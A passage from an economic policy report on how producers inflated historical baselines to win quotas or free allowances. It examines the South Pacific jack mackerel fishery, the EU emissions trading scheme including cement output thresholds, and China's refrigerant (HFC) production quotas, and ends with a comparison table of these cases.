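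Russia asked for 19,944 tonnes, the share its claimed catch would have given it, and took its objection to a panel of three experts. In the SPRFMO Review Panel's *Findings and Recommendations of the Review Panel* (2013), the experts said they could not determine where the rest of the *Lafayette*'s reported catch had come from. They agreed that the limits covered fish taken directly from the sea, not fish transferred from another ship.

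Even so, they ruled that giving Russia nothing was unjustifiable discrimination. They accepted that SPRFMO had not planned this outcome, which resulted from using 2010 as the only reference year and disregarding the one ship Russia had there. But Russia had a long history in the fishery and had taken part in the talks from the beginning. Nobody had justified the "potential windfall" for the others either, including any that had entered the fishery only after the talks began.

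The remedy left that windfall in place. Russia could fish only if the others seemed unlikely to catch the full 360,000 tonnes, and had to stop once the total catch reached that figure. The panel rejected the 19,944 tonnes because companies had already planned their season around the published limits. Late entrants kept their shares largely because SPRFMO had already announced those shares.

The ruling also exposed a practical problem with punishing false claims. SPRFMO had good reason to reject Russia's figure, but it had no other figure to use, and zero was hard to defend for a country with a real catch history. A formula that used several years of data, or specified a fallback for unreliable data, would have let SPRFMO reject the claim without excluding the country.

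### What happened to the fish

ICIJ reported that the jack mackerel stock fell by 63 percent from 2006 to 2011. The chair of the talks gave a similar figure, 65 percent between 2006 and the end of 2010, and said that the weight of spawning fish was down to 3 percent of its natural level. The decline coincided with the negotiations, but the race to add ships can explain only a small part of it, because Russia and Peru, which added the most tonnage, together took about 2 percent of the catch that SPRFMO's main participants reported for 2009.

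Chile took most of it, much from its own waters, where the standstill did not apply. A Chilean research institute had recommended a national limit of 750,000 tonnes for 2009, but the authorities set it at 1.4 million, according to figures ICIJ obtained from the campaign group Oceana. SPRFMO's scientists concluded that fishing had probably been too heavy since at least 2002. Natural causes also contributed, as the number of young fish joining the stock from 2005 to 2009 averaged only 30 percent of the long-term norm.

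The talks probably did more harm by delaying cuts than by attracting ships. In November 2009 the scientists advised urgent reductions, but delegates adopted a voluntary limit that let most participants catch as much as they had in any one of the previous three years. The first real cuts came in 2011. Even then, China agreed to reduce its catch by only 30 percent, and Cuba, the Faroe Islands, Korea and Venezuela did not accept the decision.

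The fishery recovered. In February 2025 Pew, an American charity that campaigns for fisheries protection, wrote that SPRFMO had achieved its initial goal of rebuilding the stock. Tighter limits very likely helped, and better breeding years may have too. The argument over shares continued. Russia objected to SPRFMO's jack mackerel rules again in 2023, according to the Permanent Court of Arbitration, and another review panel heard the case in The Hague that June.

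## Free emission allowances in the European Union

When the European Union opened its carbon market in January 2005, governments needed a baseline for each of more than 10,000 industrial plants, compared with ten fleets in the South Pacific talks. They set most of these baselines within about a year, using figures the plants' owners supplied. Some owners probably overstated their emissions, especially in Eastern Europe, but nobody has measured by how much. The best evidence that firms changed their actual output to get allowances comes from cement plants in 2012, under a different rule.

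An allowance permits a plant to emit one tonne of carbon dioxide. Each year the owner must hand in enough allowances to cover the plant's emissions, and can buy more or sell any left over. The market began with a pilot phase from 2005 to 2007, followed by phases in 2008–2012 and 2013–2020 and the present one, which began in 2021. In the pilot, governments had to give plants at least 95 percent of the allowances for free. *Allocation and Competitiveness in the EU Emissions Trading Scheme* (Grubb and Neuhoff, 2006) values a year's allowances at €22 billion to €66 billion, at prices of €10 to €30 each.

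### Baselines built in a hurry

Each government wrote a national plan that set a total number of allowances and divided them among plants. Buchner, Carraro and Ellerman (2006), in *The Allocation of European Union Allowances*, describe how ten countries did this. Governments had good estimates of national emissions, based on energy statistics, but few figures for individual plants. Most also lacked the legal power to demand this data, so they asked the firms for it. The firms cooperated readily because a plant without data would get no allowances.

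Germany wanted to base allowances on 1990 emissions, which would have rewarded firms for cutting early, but nobody could reconstruct plant records that old. Most countries settled for an average of two to six recent years, ending in 2003. Britain let firms drop their lowest year, and the Czech Republic sometimes used 2004 instead.

For most plants, the reference period had ended before officials asked for figures, so owners could no longer raise the baseline by burning more coal. They could still choose the higher figure wherever the records were unclear. Where officials already held data on a plant, the new figures differed from the old by up to 20 percent, which could reflect honest error as easily as exaggeration. Officials checked the claims against other information, and firms watched their competitors' claims because the national total was limited. Ireland went further and gave the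 technical work to its independent environmental agency, because an inquiry was under way into an earlier scandal over similar gifts to industry.

Most governments forecast how much each industry would emit in 2005–2007, gave the industry a total close to that forecast, and split the total among its plants by their baselines. A firm could therefore gain at the expense of other plants in its industry by claiming a larger baseline, or it could join its rivals in predicting faster growth for the whole industry. Growth predictions were harder to disprove than baseline claims. Groups of British firms persistently argued that their growth would differ from that of other firms in their sector, so the government split its 14 industrial sectors into 52.

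Buchner and colleagues mention "subtle gaming" of these forecasts but also found that forecasts restrained the firms. Every owner wanted a safety margin, and with those margins included, the total exceeded any sensible forecast for the whole industry. The European Commission, the EU's executive, also restrained firms by cutting 290 million allowances from the national plans over the three years and refusing to let governments adjust a plant's allocation afterwards.

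Even after those cuts, the totals were only about 1 percent below what industry was expected to emit. Grubb and Neuhoff note that the American market for sulphur dioxide, by comparison, required cuts of more than 50 percent from past emissions. A limit that close to the forecast requires no reduction in emissions if the forecast is just 1 percent too high.

### The first count

The Commission published the first verified emissions data on 15 May 2006. Plants in 23 countries had received 2,087.9 million allowances for 2005 and emitted 2,006.6 million tonnes, leaving a surplus of 3.9 percent. In *Over-Allocation or Abatement?*, Ellerman and Buchner (2006) analysed the figures country by country.

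| | Allowances for 2005, millions | Emissions, million tonnes | Surplus, % of allowances | Net ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lithuania | 13.5 | 6.6 | 51.1 | 1.00 |
| Denmark | 37.3 | 26.5 | 29.0 | 0.99 |
| Poland | 235.6 | 205.4 | 12.8 | 0.98 |
| France | 150.4 | 131.3 | 12.7 | 0.82 |
| Germany | 495.0 | 474.0 | 4.2 | 0.45 |
| Italy | 215.8 | 225.3 | −4.4 | −0.34 |
| United Kingdom | 206.0 | 242.5 | −17.7 | −0.72 |
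| All 23 countries | 2,087.9 | 2,006.6 | 3.9 | 0.31 |

Some of the news had come out three weeks earlier. On Monday 24 April an allowance cost €29.20. The next day the Netherlands and the Czech Republic announced that their plants had emitted 7 and 15 percent less than their allocations. Figures from France, Spain and the Walloon region of Belgium followed, and by Friday the price had fallen 54 percent, to €13.35. Traders had long known how many allowances existed, so they must have been wrong about emissions. They had either overestimated what plants would emit without a carbon price or underestimated how much plants would cut in response to one.

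The same uncertainty makes it hard to tell whether gaming caused the surplus. Ellerman and Buchner define over-allocation as giving out more allowances than plants would have needed to cover their emissions without the market. A plant can have allowances left over without over-allocation. It may have cut its emissions to sell the spare allowances, sold less of its product than it expected, or had a mild winter.

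Their net ratio, in the last column of the table, helps separate these cases. For a country with an overall surplus, it divides the net surplus by the combined surpluses of the plants that had too many allowances. For a country that fell short, it does the same with shortfalls. Good and bad luck should leave some plants with too many allowances and others with too few, which keeps the ratio well below 1. In Lithuania only three plants out of 100 ran short, so the ratio was almost exactly 1, and the most likely explanation is a general excess of allowances. Twelve countries had a ratio above 0.6. Treating their whole surplus as over-allocation gives about 100 million allowances, or 5 percent of the EU total. Ellerman and Buchner take this figure as a maximum.

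Denmark shows why it is a maximum. Denmark's ratio was 0.99, but the country had handed out 40 percent of its three-year supply of allowances in the first year. If it had divided the supply evenly across the three years, its surplus would have been about 15 percent instead of 29. Danish emissions also vary with rainfall in Norway and Sweden, because Denmark burns coal to export electricity when their reservoirs are low. Its plants emitted 30.9 million tonnes in 2002 and 36.6 million in 2003.

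Some of the surplus was also deliberate. Most governments had chosen to give manufacturers what they were expected to need and let electricity companies bear the shortage. Power stations as a group received about 3 percent fewer allowances than they needed, while steel, paper and ceramics each had a surplus of more than 15 percent.

### How far firms overstated their baselines

If firms inflated their baselines, their later emissions should look surprisingly low. The reported baselines add up to 2,078 million tonnes and roughly represent emissions in 2002. Ellerman and Buchner estimate that economic growth, less the usual improvement in efficiency, would have raised emissions to 2,150 million tonnes by 2005. Actual emissions in 2005, the market's first year, were 144 million tonnes below that estimate, an apparent cut of almost 7 percent.

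Part of that cut may not be real, because an overstated baseline makes the same emissions look like a larger reduction. For none of it to be real, firms would have had to overstate their baselines by about 5 percent in Western Europe and 12 percent in the East. Ellerman and Buchner thought errors that large and consistent were unlikely. They suggested that about half the apparent cut was real, though they said this fraction was arbitrary.

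Eastern plants seem to have cut emissions by 12.1 percent, compared with 5.4 percent in the West. The eastern figure is more suspicious because firms there had less experience of markets, and delays to national registries kept many from trading. If eastern plants actually cut emissions by only 5.4 percent, their reported baselines were about 7 percent too high. Poor records and the rapid restructuring of eastern industry could explain some of that gap without any intent to deceive.

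A second year of data changed the result little. In *Over-allocation or abatement?*, Ellerman and Buchner (2008) found that emissions over 2005 and 2006 together were about 3 percent below allocations.

Anderson and Di Maria (2011), in *Abatement and allocation in the pilot phase of the EU ETS*, used older statistics on industrial emissions instead of the firms' baselines. They fitted a dynamic panel model, which follows the same countries over many years and lets each year's emissions depend partly on the year before. They used it to predict what each country would have emitted without the market. Comparing the predictions with allowances and verified emissions, they found about 280 million excess allowances over the three years, cuts of 247 million tonnes, and 73 million tonnes of "emissions inflation", meaning emissions above the predicted level. This inflation was a little over 1 percent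 of the plants' total emissions.

A carbon price should not make anybody emit more, so the 73 million tonnes of emissions inflation need an explanation. Anderson and Di Maria suggest that firms may have been uncertain about future rules, which would fit baseline gaming, but an error in the model would look the same. The estimates also changed a great deal before publication. *Abatement and Allocation in the Pilot Phase of the EU ETS*, the working paper by Anderson, Di Maria and Convery (2009), put excess allowances at 376 million, cuts at 107 million tonnes and emissions inflation at 119 million tonnes. Those figures imply that the market slightly increased emissions, whereas the published ones imply a net cut of 174 million tonnes.

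### Why a plant might emit more

A plant that receives free allowances still has a reason to cut emissions, because each tonne it avoids leaves it with one more allowance to sell. But if the owner expects later allocations to be based on more recent emissions (known as updating), cutting now also means fewer free allowances later.

Suppose a plant receives allowances each year from 2008 to 2012 equal to its average annual emissions over three base years. Emitting an extra tonne in a base year costs the plant one allowance but earns it a third of an allowance in each of the five years, or 1.67 in total. If the allowance price stays the same, and ignoring interest, the plant makes money by polluting more. If the owner sees only a 30 percent chance that those years will be used as the base, the expected return is still half an allowance, so the carbon price has half its intended effect. Above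 60 percent, the expected return exceeds the cost.

When the Commission released the 2005 emissions data, it suggested that governments consider them in their plans for 2008–2012. Owners could no longer change their 2005 emissions, but the suggestion gave them good reason to think that emissions in later years would count towards their free allowances in later phases. Grubb and Neuhoff warned against the idea in June 2006.

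They also ranked methods of allocation by the behaviour each one rewards:

- Auctions do not reward a plant for its past at all.
- Allowances in proportion to capacity reward owners for keeping old plants open.
- Allowances in proportion to past output reward producing more.
- Allowances in proportion to past emissions reward all of this, and they also penalise a plant for becoming more efficient.

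Governments can still base a national total on recent emissions, provided they divide that total among plants in some other way, because one plant has little effect on the total.

Denmark had run its own carbon market before the EU's, and power stations that had cut emissions under it would have received fewer allowances if these had been based on past emissions. Denmark therefore gave its power stations a uniform number of allowances for each unit of electricity they had generated. Few other countries did the same in the pilot phase, because plants in the same industry often make different products. The Netherlands drew up 120 such rates, known as benchmarks, before giving up.

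From 2013, the EU used benchmarks in most industries, under common rules that replaced the national plans. A plant's free allowances depended on its past output multiplied by a benchmark, which generally reflected the cleanest tenth of plants making the same product. Dirtier plants therefore no longer received more allowances for the same output. Past output was the plant's median yearly output in 2005–2008 or 2009–2010, whichever was higher. The Commission settled the details in 2011, after both periods had ended.

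New plants had no record of past output, so officials measured their output during a start-up period. People in the cement industry said privately that, where demand was growing, this may have caused more distortion than the rules for existing plants, because a new plant had a reason to run artificially hard during that period. *EU ETS, Free Allocations and Activity Level Thresholds* (Branger, Ponssard and colleagues, 2015) reports this claim but does not test it. The paper studies existing plants in a slump.

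### Cement plants at the threshold

Each plant could use the better of two periods to set its historical level, so many cement makers had levels from the building boom before the financial crisis. By 2012 demand for cement had fallen by half or more in several countries. The EU tied each year's allowances to the previous year's output to avoid giving full allocations to nearly idle plants.

| Output, as a share of the plant's historical level | Share of free allowances the next year |
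|---|---|
| 50% or more | 100% |
| 25% to just under 50% | 50% |
| 10% to just under 25% | 25% |
| Under 10% | None |

Most of a cement plant's emissions come from making clinker, the intermediate product it grinds into cement. If a plant with a historical level of 1 million tonnes of clinker made only 400,000 tonnes because demand was weak, it would lose half its allowances. If it made another 100,000 tonnes, it would keep them all. At the 2012 price of about €8 an allowance, the allowances it saved would be worth €2.9 million, while the extra emissions would cost €0.64 million. The plant would therefore gain about €22 for every extra tonne of clinker, before any loss on making and selling it. Road transport cost about €8.60 a tonne per 100 kilometres, so the gain would have covered the cost of trucking the extra clinker about 250 kilometres.

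Output first counted in 2012, so Branger and colleagues compared what 246 clinker plants produced that year with what they would otherwise have produced. Companies keep plant output secret, but the researchers could infer it from public emissions data, because clinker is so uniform that emissions closely track output. They predicted what each plant would otherwise have produced from national cement consumption and economic growth, together with the plant's size, efficiency and distance from the coast. They ran the prediction 10,000 times to measure its uncertainty.

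| | Predicted clinker output in 2012, million tonnes | Actual output | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries with low demand | 47.2 | 54.4 | +15% |
| of which Spain | 12.4 | 16.0 | +28% |
| of which Greece | 3.6 | 5.6 | +56% |
| Countries with moderate demand | 80.2 | 79.4 | −1% |
| All | 127.4 | 133.8 | +5% |

The thresholds led the plants to make an estimated 6.4 million extra tonnes of clinker (95 percent interval: 2.3 to 10.2 million). This added 5.8 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, raising the industry's emissions by about 5 percent.

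The pattern of the excess output is stronger evidence than the total. All the excess came from countries with low demand, where many plants would otherwise have fallen below a threshold. Plants there clustered just above 25 and 50 percent of their historical levels, which the model did not predict, and only 20 plants lost allowances when 50 should have. A general error in the forecast of cement demand could explain too much output overall, but not the clustering just above the points where the allowances jumped.

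Companies with several plants could also move production between them. Judged by their emissions, one Portuguese company's three plants ran at 34, 55 and 71 percent of their historical levels in 2011, and at 64, 51 and 60 percent in 2012, when all three qualified for full allowances. A Greek company raised one plant from 34 to 49 percent, which was enough to qualify because emissions slightly understated its output. It stopped production at another, which had been running at 11 percent.

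Net clinker exports from the low-demand countries rose from 1.9 million tonnes in 2011 to 6.2 million in 2012, mostly to Africa and Latin America. Much of that increase would have happened anyway, because firms were short of customers at home. Branger and colleagues attribute 3.3 million tonnes of the surplus clinker to additional exports, either as clinker or in cement. They assume the other 3.9 million went into cement with a higher clinker content, though some of it may have stayed in storage. In Spain, the share of clinker in cement rose from 76 to 82 percent, reversing years of progress towards cleaner mixes.

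The thresholds should have reduced the industry's free allowances from 144.5 million to 123.2 million. It received 138.1 million, so firms won back about 70 percent of the intended cut. After covering their extra emissions, they had 9 million allowances left over, worth about €71 million at the time. Their profit was smaller than that because they also had to pay to dispose of clinker that nobody nearby wanted.

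These estimates depend on a prediction of what plants would have done without the rule, and on the assumption that the rule did not change the price or consumption of cement. But interviews support the main finding. In an earlier study that three of the four researchers worked on, company executives consistently confirmed that they adjusted output to reach the thresholds.

Branger and colleagues recommend giving allowances in direct proportion to current output, which removes the sudden jumps. They calculate that this would have cut free allowances by 32 percent, compared with 4 percent under the thresholds. But they assume that plants would not have produced more under such a rule. Standard theory predicts that they would, since every tonne of clinker would bring more allowances. This incentive to produce more would defeat a limit on output itself, such as an AI wafer cap.

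### The rules since 2021

The EU kept historical baselines in the current phase but made the steps in free allocation smaller. It adjusts a plant's free allowances when its average output over two years differs by more than 15 percent from the historical level. A plant whose output has fallen just past that threshold can still gain by producing slightly more, but doing so would save about 15 percent of its allowances, not half as before.

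The EU also returned to updating baselines, using reference periods that firms know in advance. Output in 2014–2018 determined the baselines for 2021–2025, and output in 2019–2023 determines those for 2026–2030. An extra tonne of output in every year of one period earns credit for about one tonne in every year of the next. That is a much weaker reward than Iran could have gained from three months of extra pumping. The 15 percent rule weakens the reward further, because a plant that inflates its baseline and then returns to normal output can lose the extra allowances once its two-year average has fallen far enough.

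On 1 January 2026, the EU also stopped basing cement makers' free allowances on clinker. Cement Europe, the industry's association, describes the replacement as a new and unclear "binder concept" in its statement *EU ETS*. Depending on how officials define a binder, a plant may gain less from making clinker that its customers do not need.

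## China's refrigerant makers and the 2020-2022 baseline

The closest industrial match to a cap on AI wafers is the limit on China's refrigerant production. A treaty set the national limit, and the government gave each company a quota. Both the limit and the quotas depended on output in 2020–2022, years that negotiators had chosen in 2016. Companies built plants before 2020, then sold refrigerant below cost during the baseline years. Their managers and China's environment ministry have both named quotas as a reason.

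The gases are hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced the ozone-destroying hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs) but are powerful greenhouse gases. Air conditioners mainly use R32 and R125, and cars use R134a. China makes about 70 percent of the world's HFCs and exports roughly half of them, according to Inside Climate News' *China Moves to Freeze Production of Climate Super-Pollutants*.

### A reference period announced four years ahead

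In October 2016, governments meeting in Kigali, Rwanda, added HFCs to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that had first limited ozone-destroying gases against a 1986 baseline. The proposed baselines for rich countries used years that had already ended, such as 2011–2013, but developing countries were still switching to HFCs and wanted room to grow. The Ozone Secretariat's *Party proposals regarding baselines, freeze dates and first reduction steps* records that China and Pakistan asked for 2019–2025 and India for 2028–2030. Even the strictest proposal for developing countries, 2017–2019, from the European Union, African states and others, used years that had not yet begun, so producers in those countries would have had time to raise their figures under any of the proposals.

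China and most other developing countries ended up with 2020–2022, while India, the Gulf states and a few others got 2024–2026. During the talks, the Centre for Science and Environment's *28th Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (2016) estimated that the treaty would avoid 64 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent if every developing country took the earlier years, and 51 billion if they all took the later ones. (The second scenario also delayed the cuts by four years, so the baseline explains only part of the gap.)

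China's limit in any year is

k × (average HFC figure for 2020–2022 + 65% of the HCFC baseline).

The HCFC baseline is an average for 2009–2010, so nobody could still change it. The factor k is 100 percent from 2024, 90 percent from 2029, 70 percent from 2035, 50 percent from 2040 and 20 percent from 2045. Production and consumption have separate limits, and each gas counts in proportion to its warming effect. Consumption means production plus imports minus exports, so unsold gas in a Chinese warehouse counts as consumed.

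One extra tonne made in one of the three reference years raises the average by a third of a tonne. The cap is proportional to the baseline, at 100 percent for five years, 90 percent for six, 70 percent for five and 50 percent for five. The extra tonne therefore allows China to make about 5.5 more tonnes in total by the end of 2044.

### Building plants and selling at a loss

The trade journal China Chemical Reporter called 2019 "a key year to fight for quotas". It reported that some producers had sped up construction to have new plants running before the reference period began. They had a precedent in R22, an HCFC that China put under production quotas in 2013. The quotas had made R22 scarce and raised its price.

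| | Capacity added in 2019, tonnes a year | Capacity in September 2022 | Output in 2021 | Output as share of capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R32 | 80,000 | 502,000 | 244,000 | 49% |
| R125 | 60,000 | 342,000 | 157,000 | 46% |
| R134a | 30,000 | 335,000 | 151,000 | 45% |

The capacity and output figures for 2021 and 2022 come from *配额之争尘埃落定 氟化工产业格局有望重塑*, a January 2023 article in the Chinese financial newspaper Securities Times, whose reporter interviewed the main producers. Juhua, the largest producer, sold 46 percent more HFCs to outside customers in 2020 than in 2019, but at prices 32 percent lower, so its revenue from those sales fell slightly. By the end of the period, producers were quoting 12,000 to 14,000 yuan a tonne for R32, which typically cost 18,000 to make.

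Juhua's net profit fell from 899 million yuan in 2019 to 95 million in 2020. Profits also fell at two smaller rivals, from 646 million to 222 million at Sanmei and from 139 million to 102 million at Yonghe. These figures cover whole companies, so they are a poor measure of what the race for quotas cost. Huatai Securities' *氟化工龙头,享制冷剂景气及产品扩容* (2023) puts Juhua's 2022 profit at 2.3 billion yuan, but also attributes the industry's weak earnings to the scramble for quotas and the expansion since 2018. Juhua evidently made good money on other products while R32 sold below cost.

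Company staff spoke openly about their motives for the surge and why it stopped at the cutoff date. A Juhua manager told Securities Times that the company had sacrificed profit in the three-year contest and would end up with the largest quota whatever the final rules were. Yonghe had stopped making R32 a month or two before the interview because its record already looked good enough for the quota it wanted. A Sanmei employee asked why anyone would go on selling at a loss in 2023, when sales no longer counted toward the baseline.

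On 28 December 2021, with one baseline year left, three Chinese ministries banned new capacity for five HFCs, including the main three, from 1 January 2022. The ban exempted projects with an approved environmental assessment, according to IGSD's *China Issues Policy to Control New Production Capacity for Selected HFCs*. It seems to have worked for R32, whose capacity rose only from 499,000 tonnes at the end of 2021 to 502,000 the following September. But half the industry's capacity was idle, so companies could still raise their output in 2022 without building anything.

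### Other reasons to expand

Growing demand would have led companies to build some new plants even without quotas. Peking University (2019) found that HFC consumption was growing by about 20 percent a year. China had also promised to cut HCFC production by 35 percent by 2020 and 67.5 percent by 2025, and air conditioner makers were replacing R22 with R32. A company that expected this growth to continue might have built plants in 2019 and later found that it had too much capacity.

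The pandemic can explain some of the low prices. The Juhua manager said the pandemic had suppressed demand for three years and expected a recovery in 2023. But a company facing weak demand would normally make less, and Juhua sold far more.

Tariffs may also have contributed. Importing countries, including the United States, have repeatedly imposed anti-dumping duties on Chinese refrigerants, which could have pushed gas back onto the home market and lowered its price. But the duties were a reason to build less, so they cannot explain the new plants. Some of the duties may themselves have been a response to producers selling below cost to build a record, as in Anderson's model of exporters who sell cheaply to win future licences, since such sales are likely to attract anti-dumping complaints.

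Demand therefore reasonably explains much of the construction before 2020, but the losses during the reference years are much harder to explain without quotas. The environment ministry reached a similar view after consulting the industry. Its explanatory note to the 2024 quota plan, *《2024年度氢氟碳化物配额总量设定与分配实施方案（征求意见稿）》编制说明*, states that producers had kept supplies ample in the reference years to raise their production quotas.

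### How Beijing divided the quotas

The treaty fixed only the national formula. Companies had to guess how the government would share out the total, and the final rules came after the reference period was over. The Ministry of Ecology and Environment's *2024年度氢氟碳化物配额总量设定与分配实施方案（征求意见稿）*, a draft from 2023, set each company's quota for each gas at

(output in 2020 + output in 2021 + output in 2022) / 3.

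The final plan came in November 2023 and limited production to 1.853 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, according to ChemRadar's *China Establishes HFCs Quota* (2023). The refrigerant makers had guessed the quota formula correctly, unlike OPEC's members in the 1980s.

Under this rule, one company's extra output did not reduce another's quota, so the companies in the "fight for quotas" were competing for customers. Each needed buyers for the gas it was making to raise its production record, and together they drove the price down.

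Overstating output on paper would have been cheaper than producing HFCs at a loss of 5,000 yuan a tonne, but the ministry sent outside inspectors and technical experts to check every HFC producer's output in the reference years. The industry's history justified the checks. Inside Climate News' *China Just Entered a Major International Climate Agreement* recounts that under an earlier United Nations scheme, HCFC-22 producers, most of them Chinese, made extra gas just to earn carbon credits for destroying a by-product.

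The formula counted output, so producers got no quota for idle capacity. Dongyue had about 60,000 tonnes of R32 capacity at the end of 2021, or 12 percent of the country's total. It received 47,000 tonnes of R32 quota, or about 20 percent of the total, according to the investor platform Futu. That suggests it had run its plants at nearly 80 percent of capacity, while the industry as a whole ran at just under half.

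Juhua received the largest total quota. Chen and Ma (2024), in *氟化工一体化龙头，HFCs配额全国第一*, put its 2024 quotas at 224,200 tonnes, or 30.7 percent of the national total. By August 2026 its share was 37.6 percent, according to CFi's *巨化股份制冷剂量价齐升 配额优势兑现盈利高增* (2026). No company could add to its 2020–2022 record by then, but companies can buy quota from each other and keep it after a merger, which may explain the rise.

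A plant that legally opened after 2022 received no quota and had to obtain some from an existing producer. A company also received no quota, however much it had produced in the past, if it had dismantled its plant or if inspectors had caught it using the plant to make ozone-destroying gases illegally.

Producers can convert part of their quota from one gas to another, as long as the total warming effect does not rise. The draft for 2024 let them increase any one gas by up to 10 percent this way, and the 2026 rules allow 30 percent, according to the commodity data company SunSirs. Under the treaty, a tonne of R125 counts as 3,500 tonnes of carbon dioxide and a tonne of R32 as 675, so within those limits a company can convert one tonne of R125 quota into about five of R32. Producing R125 in the reference years therefore also earned quota that could later be converted to R32.

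### Prices and profits under the quotas

By August 2026, R32 sold for about 65,000 yuan a tonne, around five times its price at the end of the race, and R134a cost nearly as much, according to JRJ's *国信证券：7月制冷剂价格继续上行 氟化工企业利润持续增长* (2026). Juhua's net profit rose from 943 million yuan in 2023 to 1.95 billion in 2024 and 3.78 billion in 2025. In its annual filing, Juhua (2026) attributed the 2025 increase mainly to production quotas and the higher refrigerant prices that came with them, along with better demand.

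The managers whom Securities Times interviewed had expected prices to recover in 2023, as soon as the competition for quota ended. Juhua's profit that year was less than half of what Huatai had estimated for 2022, and it doubled only after the quotas took effect. Juhua's other products also affect these figures, but the timing suggests that the quotas raised profits more than the end of the competition did.

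Making R32 at a loss appears to have been an excellent investment. A company that made one extra tonne in each of the three years, at a loss of 5,000 yuan a tonne, lost 15,000 yuan in total and gained the right to make one tonne every year from 2024. If R32 still cost 18,000 yuan a tonne to make, that right would now earn a profit of 47,000 yuan a year. Some raw materials have become more expensive since, and no one in 2020 could have known how far the price would rise. But a profit of only 3,000 yuan a tonne would have recovered the losses over the five years before the first cut (ignoring interest).

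The quota rent still depends on demand. Juhua earned 3.42 billion yuan in the first nine months of 2026, 5 percent more than a year earlier, but its third-quarter profit was 48 percent lower than its second-quarter profit, according to CFi's *巨化股份制冷剂量缩价涨 含氟新材料放量在即* (2026). Sales volumes fell 30 percent in the low season, while prices kept rising.

### How much room the limit leaves

China's HFC consumption in 2023 was 769.4 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, 85 percent of the limit that took effect in 2024. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, described this gap as room for a 15 percent increase in *China's emissions of climate-harming refrigerants now more than a fifth*. The gap is 15 percent of the limit, but consumption could rise by over 17 percent from its 2023 level before reaching that limit. Even after the limit falls by 10 percent in 2029, China could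 consume 45 million tonnes more than it did in 2023.

The HCFC part of the baseline is probably a bigger cause of this slack than the race. *Risks to environmental integrity of the Paris Agreement* (Green Cooling Initiative, 2021) explains that negotiators added 65 percent of the old HCFC baseline because they expected developing countries to still be using about that much in 2020. Many countries cut their use faster, but the addition stays the same no matter how little HCFC a country still uses.

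The HCFC addition to China's consumption limit can be estimated from the country's first HCFC quotas, in 2013, which totalled 426,400 tonnes. R22 made up about 72 percent of that total, and about two thirds of the total was for domestic use. The treaty counts a tonne of R22 as 1,810 tonnes of carbon dioxide. If two thirds of the R22 was also for domestic use, R22 alone added about 240 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent to the limit. EIA found that China's 2023 consumption was 135 million tonnes below the limit, so without the HCFC addition it would have been above the limit, even if producers had inflated their figures.

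By the same method, R22 contributed about 360 million tonnes to the production limit, which leaves at most 1.49 billion for actual HFC output in 2020–2022. If companies made a tenth of that output only to win quota, they raised the national limit by about 150 million tonnes, or 8 percent. The tenth is an assumption, because no available figures separate the inflation from ordinary growth. *Alternative routes to green low carbon refrigerant transformation* (Hu, 2023) gives 2019 production as 1.6 billion tonnes, but that figure seems to include other fluorinated gases, so it can't serve as a starting point.

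R32 became five times as expensive despite ample room under the consumption limit, probably because Beijing did not hand out the whole limit. In 2024 the ministry held back some of the HCFC part because it feared adding to the existing oversupply. It also issued quotas gas by gas, so spare quota for one gas did little to relieve a shortage of another. The scarcity that made the producers rich therefore came largely from the government's restraint. If it had allocated everything the treaty allowed, the limit might have had little effect.

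The ministry's production limit stayed at 1.853 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent in the draft plan for 2025, according to *制冷剂配额长期约束，看好R22及R32景气度延续* (Yang and Zhang, 2024). But the quotas it issued, measured in tonnes of gas, grew from roughly 730,000 in 2024, judging by Juhua's share, to 797,845 in 2026. The appliance industry association CHEAA reported that the latest increase was meant to ease shortages and steady prices for manufacturers.

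### The same race in India and the Gulf

For countries with the later baseline, the reference period ends at the close of 2026 and limits begin in 2028. India also plans to consider plant capacity when it permits production. In April 2026 its environment ministry described rules that would ban new HFC capacity after 1 January 2028 and take account of each plant's capacity on that date (MoEFCC 2026). An Indian company therefore has a reason to finish a plant by then even if it has no customers for the gas.

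Indian companies have announced 70,000 tonnes of new R32 capacity, but CFi's *制冷剂配额收紧叠加成本回落 景气度延续价格上行* (2026) says that some of it will probably not run, because raw materials are short and the plants are unreliable. Growing demand for air conditioning could explain much of this construction, as it could in China in 2019. Importing countries can also raise their consumption baselines by buying more before the baseline period ends. In September, CFi's *巨化股份三代制冷剂量价齐升 四代+新材料打开高弹性* (2026) reported that Chinese exporters might receive a cluster of orders because several foreign markets were in their last reference year.

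Juhua is also taking part in this round through its 90 percent-owned plant in the United Arab Emirates. Juhua told shareholders in April that it would help the plant compete for HFC quotas and make sure it ran at full load during the "key quota period". The war that broke out in the Gulf in the first quarter of 2026 may have prevented that. The plant's revenue was 30 million yuan that quarter, compared with 461 million in all of 2025.

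## Which baseline rules discourage inflation, and what they cost

The negotiators in Kigali named the reference years for refrigerants four years before they began, and the industry used that time to inflate its baseline. Governments can set baselines in other ways, each of which changes either what producers know in advance or what it costs them to raise the baseline.

| Case | What counted | Did producers know the period in advance? | How fast could they raise the figure? | What they did | Did it pay? |
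|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPEC reserves, 1980s | Stated reserves, under a formula OPEC never adopted | OPEC never set one | At once, by announcement | Five members added 237 billion barrels | Little sign of it |
| OPEC+ audit, 2026 | Capacity, as engineers estimated it | Yes | Slowly, by drilling | Iraq claimed 4 to 6 percent more than the auditors found | Undecided until 2027 |
| US surf clams, 1980s | Average catch over 1970–88, and boat capacity | Owners expected it from the mid-1980s | Within a season, with idle boats | Probably sent out some idle boats to build a record | Yes, because those years counted |
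| Jack mackerel, 2007–09 | Tonnage of active ships | Partly | Within weeks, since one tow was enough | Added about 10 percent to the fleet, without double counting and one disputed ship | For fleet limits, but not for later catch shares |
| EU emissions, 2005–07 | Past emissions, as firms reported them | No, for most plants | Only on paper | Probably overstated some figures, mostly in the East | Probably, by an unknown amount |
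| EU cement, 2012 | Output against fixed thresholds | Yes | Within months, in underused kilns | Made about 6.4 million extra tonnes of clinker | Yes |
| Chinese HFCs, 2020–22 | Average output over three years | Yes, four years ahead | Within months, once plants stood idle | Built plants and sold below cost | Yes, very well |

Cement and refrigerant makers spent money to inflate their figures. They knew which output would count, they had idle capacity, and officials could check what they made. OPEC's members faced no check and just announced new numbers. Iraq's claim in 2026 stayed close to the auditors' figure. In that case, the measure was slow to change and engineers were about to inspect it.

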